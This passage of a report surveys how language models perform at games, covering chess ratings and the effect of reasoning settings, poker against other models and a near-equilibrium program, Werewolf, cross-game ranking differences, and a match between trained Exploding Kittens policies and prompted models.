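| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | 252 |
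| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | – | 0 |

By these ratings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would score about 86% against o3 and more than 99% against Claude Opus 4.5. The order of the two Gemini models is uncertain, as is that of o3 and GPT-5.2. Newer models are not always better at chess, even when they come from the same company. For example, o3, released in April 2025, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which came out eight months later.

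Google DeepMind also played the models against Stockfish at several skill levels to estimate their approximate ratings on an outside scale. It interpolated from the ratings of those levels on CCRL, a rating list for chess engines. It warns that these estimates are less reliable for models weaker or stronger than all the Stockfish levels used, which matters most at the bottom of the table.

Google DeepMind also used Stockfish to find where the games were decided, converting the engine's evaluation of each position into a chance of winning and averaging the results by how far the game had progressed. The models were roughly level in the opening, but large differences appeared quickly in the middlegame. From then on, the two Gemini models steadily increased their advantage, while DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models steadily fell further behind. By the final stage, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was almost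 certain to win against most opponents, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview the main exception.

### How much of this is memory?

Liu and colleagues, describing Carlini's work on the 2023 model, write that closer analysis suggested it relied more on memorised patterns than on reasoning. The same suspicion applies to later models, since the web contains many chess books and game databases. It could mean either that models know openings by heart or that their strength comes from games they have seen.

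The first is very likely true. Game Arena's models favoured the Sicilian Defence and made few invalid moves early on, and even the weak ones stayed level for the first part of the game.

The evidence for the second version is much weaker. With Game Arena's varied openings, no rating changed by more than 75 points, and the ranking stayed the same except that the top two swapped places. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one favourite opening, but it can't show much about memory because the openings are only one move long for each side.

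The middlegame results are better evidence that the strongest models do more than recall openings. Recall should have put them ahead early, but they gained their advantage later. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^47 possible chess positions, and most amateur games reach an unrecorded position before they are half over. Games against a random player leave the known openings even sooner, and o3 at medium reasoning still won all of its games against one. Beating a random player takes little skill, but it does require a plan for positions that no book covers.

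The models may still rely on looser memory, such as knowledge of typical plans and tactical patterns, which human players also learn. Kelly reports that the Gemini 3 models' reasoning refers to ideas such as piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Those terms are common in chess books, so the models could use them without the ideas guiding their moves. A stronger test would use Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and makes opening knowledge nearly useless.

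### The standing in late 2026

The LLM CHESS results above cover models up to spring 2025, and the Game Arena results cover models of February 2026. For newer models, the best available figures come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which includes Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows a selection from that list, with each model's reasoning setting where the list states one.

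| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos (engine with search) | 2357 | fixed | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
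| Maia-1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1072 | 882–1261 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1010 | 657–1364 | 17 |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

The finding that no language model can beat Maia-1100 is therefore out of date. Fourteen entries on the full list, counting each reasoning setting separately, have intervals entirely above Maia-1100's rating. Seven of those intervals are also entirely above the rating of Maia-1900, a version that imitates stronger players. The earliest of the 14 entries is Gemini 3 Pro Preview from November 2025, so the change came within months of the models Liu and colleagues tested.

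The leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to roughly 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. This would make it a strong club player, though with only 13 games played, the margin of error is about 200 points either way, not counting any error in the conversion. The win–loss records can't be compared directly, because stronger models face stronger opponents. GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning lost more games than it won (22 wins, 28 losses and 11 draws) but ranks far above models with better records.

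Game Arena and this leaderboard both put the Gemini 3 models well ahead of o3, and o3 ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the gaps differ in size. Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads o3 by 316 points in Game Arena and by 629 here, at its high setting. The gap between two players that never change also depends on the rating scale. Maia-1100 is 696 points above the random player in ChessArena and 1,228 points above it on this leaderboard. ChessArena calculated both ratings from its own games, while the leaderboard fixed both in advance and gave the random player 400 only because Lichess allows no lower rating.

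That choice makes the bottom half of the list hard to interpret. Seventy entries are rated below the random player, including the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at −53. In LLM CHESS, the same model drew 27 of 30 games against a random player. The difference probably has more to do with the rules for illegal moves than with how well the model plays chess. GPT-4o could ask for the legal moves in LLM CHESS, but here it had to work them out, and one in six of its first attempts was illegal.

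Illegal moves matter much less for the strongest models. Gemini 4 Carbon, set to medium reasoning, made a legal move on 99.8% of its first attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, set to high reasoning, did so on 99.5%, so their ratings mostly reflect how good their moves were.

### Does longer reasoning help?

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct remains the highest-rated non-reasoning model in the table more than three years after its release. GPT-5.2 is rated only 645 with reasoning turned off. The progress on this list since 2023 has come from models that reason before they move.

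Within a single model, the effect of reasoning varies a great deal. These are the leaderboard's ratings at different settings, with the number of games in brackets:

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 328 (20) | 649 (36) | 1866 (27) | 1755 (18) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | – | – | 623 (34) | 1963 (51) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (68) | – | – | 1072 (62) | – |
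| GPT-5.5 | 103 (20) | 523 (47) | 464 (41) | 378 (38) | 501 (55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 (23) | 1507 (21) | 1587 (23) | 1495 (17) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 1864 (14) | 1996 (61) | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2150 (10) | 2243 (13) | 2101 (1) | – |

Both Gemini 3 models gained more than 1,200 points when their reasoning setting was raised by one step, far more than chance could explain. GPT-5.5 improved when reasoning was turned on but not at higher settings, although its games cost at least eight times as much at the highest setting as at the low one. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped improving after the medium setting. Models usually make a large gain at one setting and change little beyond it, but that setting differs between models.

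Each company defines its own settings, so their names are a poor guide to how much a model reasons. Cost per game is a rough substitute. Gemini 3 Pro Preview cost about $0.26 a game at medium and $2.19 at high, so the large jump in its rating came with roughly eight times the spending. Gemini 4 Carbon reached a higher rating for $0.35 a game.

Some of the gain comes from fewer forfeits. On first attempts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview made illegal moves 4.8% of the time at medium and 0.3% at high. If half of all retries also failed because the model was stuck on the same difficulty, it would get through 40 moves without forfeiting in about 38% of games at medium and 94% at high. Under these rules, a model's rating would rise considerably even if reasoning only helped it check whether its moves were legal.

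Part of the improvement also comes from better moves. In LLM CHESS, o4-mini's blunders fell from 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning to 4.2% at medium, and its share of best moves rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Kolasani and colleagues found that scores against the random player rose by up to 15 percentage points from low to medium reasoning and by up to 20 from low to high. These gains look small compared with the ones above, partly because a model that already wins most of its games has little room to improve.

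Models play worse when they aren't allowed to reason. Three models played in ChessArena with the legal moves in the prompt, both in a mode that allowed reasoning (Blitz) and in one that didn't (Bullet). In Bullet, GPT-4.1's rating was 103 points lower, Qwen3-235B's 114 and DeepSeek-V3's 171. Each difference is small enough to be chance on its own, but all three models were rated lower.

Running several copies of a model in parallel seems to help less than letting one reason for longer. Kolasani and colleagues had three copies of o4-mini at low reasoning propose replies, which o4-mini at medium reasoning then combined. Against Dragon's weakest level, the group did slightly better than o4-mini at medium reasoning alone, and five copies did no better than three. A possible explanation is that the copies tend to overlook the same things.

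### Other games

There is much less evidence from other games with perfect information. Google DeepMind reviewed earlier benchmarks that tested models on a range of games and concluded that even strong models had trouble with perfect-information games that involve no chance. Most of those benchmarks date from 2023 to 2025, so they cover roughly the generation of models that lost to Maia-1100. Given the chess results since then, the conclusion may not hold for the models of late 2026.

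Chess may also favour language models. The web contains a huge number of annotated games, in a notation that a language model can read directly, and nobody outside the companies can check how much of this material a model was trained on. Lucca's hexfolk avoids this problem, but the language models that played it were small, and small models also do badly at chess. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger relative of the Llama model that lost to random play in hexfolk, has a rating of −500 on the chess leaderboard. Testing a frontier model on a newly invented game would show how far its skill extends beyond familiar material much better than a chess rating does.

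## How well do they play poker and other games with hidden information?

A perfect chess player never needs to randomise, but a poker player whose bets follow its cards too predictably gives the cards away.

### Why good play has to be mixed

Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple example of exploitability. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with one point at stake per round. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. This is the most any opponent can gain on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

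For a two-player game in which one side wins what the other loses, the definition is

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, σ), with the minimum over all opposing policies σ.

Here u(π, σ) is the average result of policy π against σ, and v is the value of the game, meaning the average result when both sides play perfectly. A policy with an exploitability of zero is an equilibrium policy, so even an opponent who knows it in full cannot push its average result below v. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero and the only equilibrium policy is to choose each option with probability one third.

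Poker works the same way. In the Kuhn poker policy mentioned earlier, the first player always bets with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. This is an equilibrium policy if that player also calls two times in three after checking the queen when the opponent bets. It loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because acting first is a disadvantage.

If the first player stops bluffing with the jack, an opponent who sticks to an equilibrium policy gains nothing, because against that policy the first player loses one chip on average with a jack, whether betting or checking. But an opponent who notices the change can stop calling with the queen. The first player then wins less with the king, and their average loss doubles to 1/9 of a chip. Never bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 1/18 of a chip per hand, but this weakness would not show up in a match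 against an equilibrium player.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call it a frequency mistake when a player uses an action that belongs to good play but with the wrong probability. An expected-value mistake is an action that a perfect player would never take and that loses chips even against an equilibrium opponent, such as folding the king in Kuhn poker.

Random sampling lets a language model mix its actions at any temperature above zero. Even then, a model can fail in two ways that *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) distinguishes. It may choose the wrong probabilities, or it may choose the right ones but fail to follow them. The paper's experiments use matching pennies, a two-option relative of rock-paper-scissors, and let models request random numbers instead of producing the randomness themselves.

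Calculating exploitability requires the policy's probabilities in every situation that can arise. This is easy for Kuhn poker, but the game tree of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the usual test for poker programs, has more than 10^164 nodes according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). The evidence for full-size poker therefore comes from matches.

### Poker between language models

Google DeepMind ran a poker round robin among ten models from February 2026. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. The harness mirrored the deals, as described earlier, and made a model check or fold after two illegal actions in a row.

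| Model | BB/100 | Hands entered | Big blind folded to a raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96.4% | 7.6% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 88.9% | 21.9% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 82.9% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 69.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 78.6% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 55.2% | 43.8% |
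| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 89.6% | 20.8% |

The three biggest winners entered around 90% of their hands or more, meaning they put in chips beyond the forced bets. That would be reckless at a full table but makes more sense against a single opponent, who usually has a weak hand too. But GPT-5 mini also entered about 90% of its hands, and it lost more than the 75 BB/100 that a player would lose by folding every hand to an opponent who always raises.

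GPT-5.2's lead is unlikely to be due to luck, since its 95% interval doesn't overlap with any other model's. It was also the only model with an advantage over every opponent, winning 57% to 76% of its matches against each.

The other results depend heavily on which models took part. The models win chips only from each other, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of all the losses. Split evenly among the other nine models, those losses would have added 10.5 BB/100 to each one's result, which is most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's +12.8. The actual split was uneven, as Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player overall, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 65% of its own. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, so its third place comes from large wins over a few opponents.

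None of this shows that GPT-5.2 is close to an equilibrium. The rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock too often wins 0.25 points per round against someone who always chooses scissors, while an equilibrium player only breaks even. The more exploitable player wins more because its mistake happens to work against this opponent. Game Arena's set-up also rewards finding opponents' weaknesses, since the models are given every earlier hand of an episode, including both players' cards.

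A loss is more informative than a win about a player's exploitability, which is how much the player would lose to the best possible opponent. Once luck is accounted for, the loss to any one opponent is a minimum for exploitability, while a player that wins could still lose heavily to a different opponent.

### Matches against a near-equilibrium program

Provost and colleagues had language models play poker against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program. Its makers trained it by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands, and it closely approximates an equilibrium policy during the game. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

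Each model played 5,000 hands with 200 big blinds per player, twice as many as in Game Arena. The prompt listed the cards, the betting so far, the allowed actions and the range of legal raises. The models had no tools and no record of earlier hands.

Luck would normally hide the difference in skill in a match of this length, so Provost and colleagues used AIVAT, a statistical method that corrects for luck without favouring either player. It averages over all the hands the program could have held, then subtracts estimates of how much the cards and the program's random choices happened to help the model. GPT-5.4, at its extra-high reasoning setting, finished its match 29.1 BB/100 ahead in chips. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced the lead to 5.5. The corrections took off another 9.6 for the cards and 13.8 for the program's choices, which left a loss of 17.8. Without AIVAT,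 a match would need about ten times as many hands to give the same precision.

Li and colleagues later added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which each played at least 5,000 hands against the same program in April and May 2026.

| Player | Luck-adjusted BB/100 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 | ±4.9 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | ±5.5 |
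| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | ±7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | ±13.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 | ±3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 |
| Random player | −284.9 | ±29.6 |

Every model lost. The differences among the top few are small enough to be chance, but the improvement since GPT-4 is too large for that. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as it would have by folding every hand, and GPT-5.3 lost a quarter as much. Reasoning helps in poker, as it does in chess. GPT-5.4 lost about 40 fewer big blinds per 100 hands with reasoning than without it.

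A loss of 13 to 16 BB/100 is large, given that Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual winnings at around 5 BB/100. But Slumbot, a champion program from 2018, lost to the same opponent by 19.4 BB/100, so the best prompted models did about as well as Slumbot. This comparison is indirect, because the Slumbot match was four years earlier and nobody has published a match between Slumbot and these models. Similar losses to one opponent also don't mean that the two would be evenly matched with each other.

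Grok 4's results show that performance against other language models predicts little about performance against a poker program. Grok 4 won 27.1 BB/100 in Game Arena, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15.2. Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 did no better than folding every hand and lost about twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro. The two tests differed in stack size, prompt and access to earlier hands, which may account for part of the reversal. A style that takes chips from players who fold or call too often would also do worse against a program that does neither.

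GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent, so the losses in the table come only from expected-value mistakes. They are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, which is probably much higher. When Provost and colleagues charted GPT-5.3's play before the first shared cards were dealt, they found that it re-raised from the big blind only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold to every re-raise unless they had a strong hand. In general, the models mixed their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI did.

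A more elaborate harness can reduce the losses. In the system of Li and colleagues, code classifies the situation, selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions, from which the model picks one. GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 BB/100, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. This is tool-assisted play, because the code rules out many legal actions on strategic grounds. A version with no language model, which always took the first action the code allowed, lost 13.2 BB/100, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt. The combination did better than either the code or the model alone, so the model's choices must have helped.

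All these matches predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Smaller poker games and single decisions

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an early test of language models on full-size poker, uses 11,000 situations for which a solver has calculated the right action. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models struggled on it. This kind of test takes few resources and avoids the luck of the cards, but the share of right answers doesn't show how much the wrong ones would lose, or whether a model mixes its actions sensibly across many hands. Provost and colleagues add that the hand-picked situations in *PokerBench* don't cover the full range of the game.

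Lin and colleagues had eight models play two smaller games without tools. Leduc hold'em has six cards, with one private card for each player and one shared card. Limit Texas hold'em uses the full deck but fixes the bet sizes. Three of the models' four opponents in each game (NFSP, DQN and DMC) were trained by reinforcement learning. The fourth used counterfactual regret minimisation, with CFR+ for Leduc and a neural-network version, DeepCFR, for limit hold'em. Each pair played 50 deals twice, with the seats swapped. The table gives the total chips won or lost by five of the models against three of the four opponents in each game.

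| Model | Leduc: DQN | Leduc: DMC | Leduc: CFR+ | Limit: DQN | Limit: DMC | Limit: DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +60.5 | −22 | −24 | 0 | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | +53 | −43 | −8 | −45.5 | −32 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +20 | −33.5 | −8 | +111 | −58 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −18 | −18 | −25 | −53.5 | −73.5 | −57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −161 | −124 | −114 | −232.5 | −136 | −323.5 |

One hundred games are too few to make most of these numbers reliable individually. If three chips change hands in a typical game of Leduc, luck alone could shift a total by almost 60 chips either way. The pattern across models is more convincing, because all eight lost to the regret-minimising program in both games, and all eight also lost to DMC. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models can exploit opponents that are not near an equilibrium. Some of the results against DQN and NFSP support this,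 but those against DMC do not. The models are also old by now, with none more recent than spring 2025.

In small games, researchers can compare every decision with an equilibrium policy. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, did this for three open-weight, non-reasoning models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a bidding game called Goofspiel, Liar's Dice with one die each, and Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board, a connection game in which the opponent's stones are hidden. The models played three or four opponents in each game, including an equilibrium program and one that always bets.

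The simplest failure was to choose the same action regardless of the situation. Kingston and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero and checked, for each combination of model, game and opponent, whether the model's action ever changed with its cards or the earlier play when the legal actions stayed the same. In ten of the 38 combinations where the equilibrium policy varied its action, the model never did. OLMo-2-13B, for example, ignored its card in Kuhn poker, while Qwen2.5-14B always took its card into account.

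Whether a model responds to its private information can change with the prompt and the temperature. In Kuhn poker, with an earlier version of the prompt, OLMo responded to its card most of the time and Mistral-Nemo never did. With the final version, Mistral-Nemo mostly responded and OLMo did not. Raising the temperature to 0.2 also reduced the number of combinations with an unvarying action from 16 to five, out of 46 that could be tested.

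Kingston and colleagues also calculated how much expected value each action lost compared with the best one, across 180 combinations, some of which gave the model a memory of earlier hands. The models lost less than a random player in 100 combinations and more in 39. In the other 41, the result was unclear, or the model repeated a single policy so exactly that the result was not statistically meaningful. In a separate test, the models often didn't act on their stated beliefs about the hidden state.

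Scoring decisions in this way can detect a lucky win, but it counts every departure from one particular equilibrium as a mistake. For example, a model would lose points for playing the best response to an opponent that always bets, because that response differs from equilibrium play.

### Werewolf, where talking is the move

The hidden information in Werewolf is the players' loyalties, rather than their cards as in poker. The main moves in Werewolf are public statements, so a model's skill with language is part of its skill at the game.

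Win rates are a poor measure here because players win and lose as teams, and some roles are easier to win with. Google DeepMind therefore used 31,472 games to estimate how much each model adds to its team's chances of winning in each role, and combined the estimates into one rating.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked highest. They helped their team both as werewolves, who have to deceive, and in the village roles, which have to find the deceivers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their team as the seer. The seer learns other players' roles at night and must share this knowledge convincingly without attracting suspicion, which Google DeepMind suggests these models struggled to do. GPT-5 mini lowered its team's chances in every role.

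Only language models took part, so the ratings measure how well they play Werewolf relative to each other, not how any of them would do against people. There is also no equilibrium program to compare them with, because players can make far too many different statements for the game to be solved.

### How the ranking changes from game to game

The two Gemini 3 models led both chess and Werewolf in February 2026 but finished sixth and eighth of ten in poker. GPT-5.2 came first in poker and fourth in chess. For the ten models that played both chess and poker, the rank correlation between the two games is 0.16, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

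That comparison covered only ten models, but a larger one suggests the same conclusion. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended Game Arena to ten games and 39 models, with results up to November 2026. Chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action have perfect information. The other five games hide something from the players: poker, a larger version of Dark Hex, a bargaining game with private valuations, a team word game similar to Codenames, and Coin Game, in which teammates must coordinate without talking.

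Twenty-eight of the models have a poker rating. These are the positions of some of them among those 28:

| Model | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 28 |

The correlation between these models' rankings in chess and poker is 0.34. It is higher for chess and checkers, which are both board games, but still only 0.57. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall rating and leads in chess, but it finished last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes.

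Two models with the same overall strength can therefore have quite different skills. In an earlier version of the ratings, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only four points apart. When they played each other, Opus won at every board game with perfect information except chess, and Sol won at poker and bargaining.

The order of the models in poker seems stable. The five models that played in both February and the later comparison finished in the same order both times: GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 mini. This is reassuring because the two rankings use different measures, with the later one counting who wins each 100-hand episode regardless of the margin.

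Newer models have improved less at poker than at chess, at least when they play each other. GPT-6 Astra's ratings imply that it would win about 61% of poker episodes against GPT-5.2 but score about 97% against it at chess. Plomecka and colleagues had to spend heavily on poker to measure such small differences, and it accounted for 72.5% of the roughly $1.4 million that the ten games cost.

### Do models do better in games of chance?

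*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared language models across ten games and concluded that they failed at deterministic games with complete information but were competitive at games involving chance. Google DeepMind's review of earlier research reached almost the opposite conclusion, that strong models had even more trouble with hidden information than with games like chess.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured success. *GTBench* scored the outcomes of games, and luck narrows the gap between the outcomes of strong and weak players. If results over 100 hands of poker have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds, a model that loses 13 BB/100 on average to a near-equilibrium program will still finish ahead in about 45% of 100-hand sessions. In chess, a player 800 Elo points weaker than its opponent scores about 1%. Counting wins would therefore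 make the poker player look much more competitive than the chess player, even if both were equally far from the best possible play.

The ratings from Plomecka and colleagues are also closer together in games with hidden information. The gap between the best and the worst model ranges from 317 to 706 points in the five such games, compared with 907 to 1,648 in the five with perfect information. The narrower gaps don't mean that the weak models play these games well. Luck is one reason for them, but the gap is also narrow in Dark Hex, which has no chance events, so uncertainty about the opponent's position must have a similar effect.

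The claim in *GTBench* thus holds for the share of games won, which is what the paper measured, but later work gives little support for it as a claim about skill. The best prompted models of spring 2026 still lost heavily to a near-equilibrium poker program after AIVAT corrected for luck. It is unclear whether they are closer to perfect play in poker than in chess, because poker results in big blinds can't be compared directly with chess results in Elo points.

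## What happens when prompted models and trained policies play the same game?

Few researchers have compared a prompted model and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same game under the same conditions. In one careful match at a card game, the trained policies won almost nine games out of ten. But in some arcade games and puzzles, a language model did better than networks trained on those games.

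### What a fair comparison needs

Both players should receive the same information. A harness that turns a network's input into text can easily add useful information, such as a remark that the king is in check, or omit some. If a mask limits the trained policy to legal moves, the prompted player should get a list of those moves.

A match between a prompted model and a trained policy should be long enough to estimate the win rate precisely, with each side playing each seat equally often. For two evenly matched players, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points after 100 games and 2 points after 2,400.

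Training is harder to equalise because a policy network usually starts with random parameters and learns only from its practice games, while a language model may have been trained on rulebooks, strategy guides and thousands of recorded games. If the trained policy loses, its training may have ended too early. A study should therefore report how long the policy trained, against whom, and whether it used search, as the strongest hexfolk program did. It should also report which language model the policy faced, at what reasoning setting, and what each move cost.

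### Training policies for Exploding Kittens

Ananda Kumar's *ALPHA-KITTEN* (2026) met most of these conditions with Exploding Kittens, a short card game with a lot of luck. The two-player version uses 51 cards. Each player starts with eight, including one Defuse, and the other 35 form a draw pile that contains one Exploding Kitten. Players normally end their turn by drawing a card, and they lose if they draw the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse. Other cards let a player skip the draw, pass turns to the opponent, look at the next cards in the pile or cancel the opponent's move. Neither player can see the other's hand or the order of the pile.

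The trained policies take as input 512 numbers describing the game state, including the player's own hand, the discards, the size of the opponent's hand and the number of turns the player must still take. They choose among 186 actions, with illegal ones masked out. The only reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game.

Training began with five networks, each using a different algorithm and playing 250,000 games against a random player. By the end, they won between 63% and 84% of these games. In four of the five training recipes, a larger network then learned to copy six teachers, either the five networks and a rule-based bot or six saved versions of a single network. This step helped less than one might expect. One student that had copied six different teachers was rated about 100 points below the best of them.

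The final stage was league self-play, in which the network plays 1.25 million games against a growing pool of opponents. The pool contains fixed opponents, such as the teachers and the random player, and frozen copies of the network itself, with a new copy added every 10,000 games. If the network's recent score against an opponent is *x*, that opponent gets the weight

w = x(1 − x).

An opponent that the network beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.09. The program uses these weights for 70% of its choices and picks at random for the rest, so close matches are more common but old opponents can still be chosen.

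Ananda Kumar trained each recipe twice, with two ways of learning from the results. In one, the network plays 64 games in a row against the same opponent, and every move in a game receives the value

A = (result − average result) / standard deviation.

If the network wins 40 of the 64 games, each move in a won game gets a value of about +0.77 and each move in a lost game gets about −1.29. Training then makes moves with positive values more likely and moves with negative values less likely. A poor move in a won game also gets a positive value, but such errors tend to cancel out over many games. The other method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adds an estimate of the chance of winning from each position, so each move gets its own value. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update.

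This produced ten training runs. Ananda Kumar selected the 20 best saved networks after almost 900,000 games between candidates. Two of the 20 came from the recipe that skipped copying and started networks in the league with random weights, so a network could reach this level without teachers.

### The match against two language models

The prompted players were Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, both open-weight models. The harness translated the 512 numbers into plain text, without adding or removing information, and listed the legal moves. It replaced any unusable reply with a random legal move and allowed no retries. Each model played 4,400 games, 200 against each of the 20 trained networks, the random player and the rule-based bot.

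The table shows the share of games each player won. The last column averages the 20 networks' results against the two simple opponents, from 1,000 games each.

| Opponent | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-31B | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained networks | 10.5% | 13.3% | – |
| Random player | 50.0% | 66.0% | 90.1% |
| Rule-based bot | 74.0% | 84.0% | 94.4% |

A score of *p* for the stronger side corresponds to a rating gap of

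400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The trained networks won 89.5% of their games against Qwen, a gap of about 372 points, and 86.7% against Gemma, a gap of about 326. Each percentage is based on 4,000 games, so the margin of error is about one percentage point.

The random player won 9.9% of its games against the same 20 networks. Qwen won 10.5%, which is too close to count as better and fits its even record against the random player. Gemma was clearly better than the random player, but by a much smaller margin than the trained networks were.

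Gemma and Qwen lost because they chose weak legal moves. In particular, they rarely used one of the strongest attacks, which the prompt had explained. The harness could parse every reply from both models, so formatting doesn't explain the losses. Illegal moves were also rare: Gemma chose one 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and Qwen never did.

The match had some flaws, but they probably didn't favour the trained networks. A network always moved first during training, so it played half of the test games from a seat it had never practised from. The player who moved first won 63.4% of games between trained networks. The 512-number observation also doesn't identify an opponent's card when the player may cancel it. This affected 11.3% of decisions in games between trained networks, and the language models lacked the same information.

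The main limitation is that both language models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The choice of model can make a large difference. In poker, GPT-4 lost about ten times as much as GPT-5.5 to the same program. Nobody has published a match between a frontier model and the Exploding Kittens networks, so the gap of more than 300 points has been shown only for open models of about 30 billion parameters.

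### What a single rating hides

Qwen won 74% of its games against a bot with hand-written rules but only half against a player that moves at random. All 20 trained networks also did better against the bot than against the random player. The simplest explanation is that the bot is worse than random play. Ananda Kumar does not report a match between the bot and the random player, so it remains possible that the bot would win, which would make Qwen's results a cycle.

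A single rating fits Gemma's results less well. A rating based on its games against the trained networks predicts that Gemma would score about 58% against the random player and 72% against the bot, but it scored 66% and 84%. Rating Gemma only on games against strong opponents therefore underestimates how well it does against weak ones.

True cycles are a bigger problem for ratings. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts an even score in every match, although the same player always wins. If a second scissors player joins, the rock player's rating rises, even though that player still chooses rock every time.

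Ananda Kumar found such cycles among the trained networks. Among the 20 highest-rated networks in a tournament of 50, 15% of the 1,140 possible trios formed a cycle, in which each network beat one of the other two and lost to the other. Some of these cycles are probably due to chance, because a quarter of trios would form one if the players were equal. Individual pairs give better evidence. In 26 of 190 pairs, the lower-rated network won by a statistically significant margin, while chance alone would produce about five such results.

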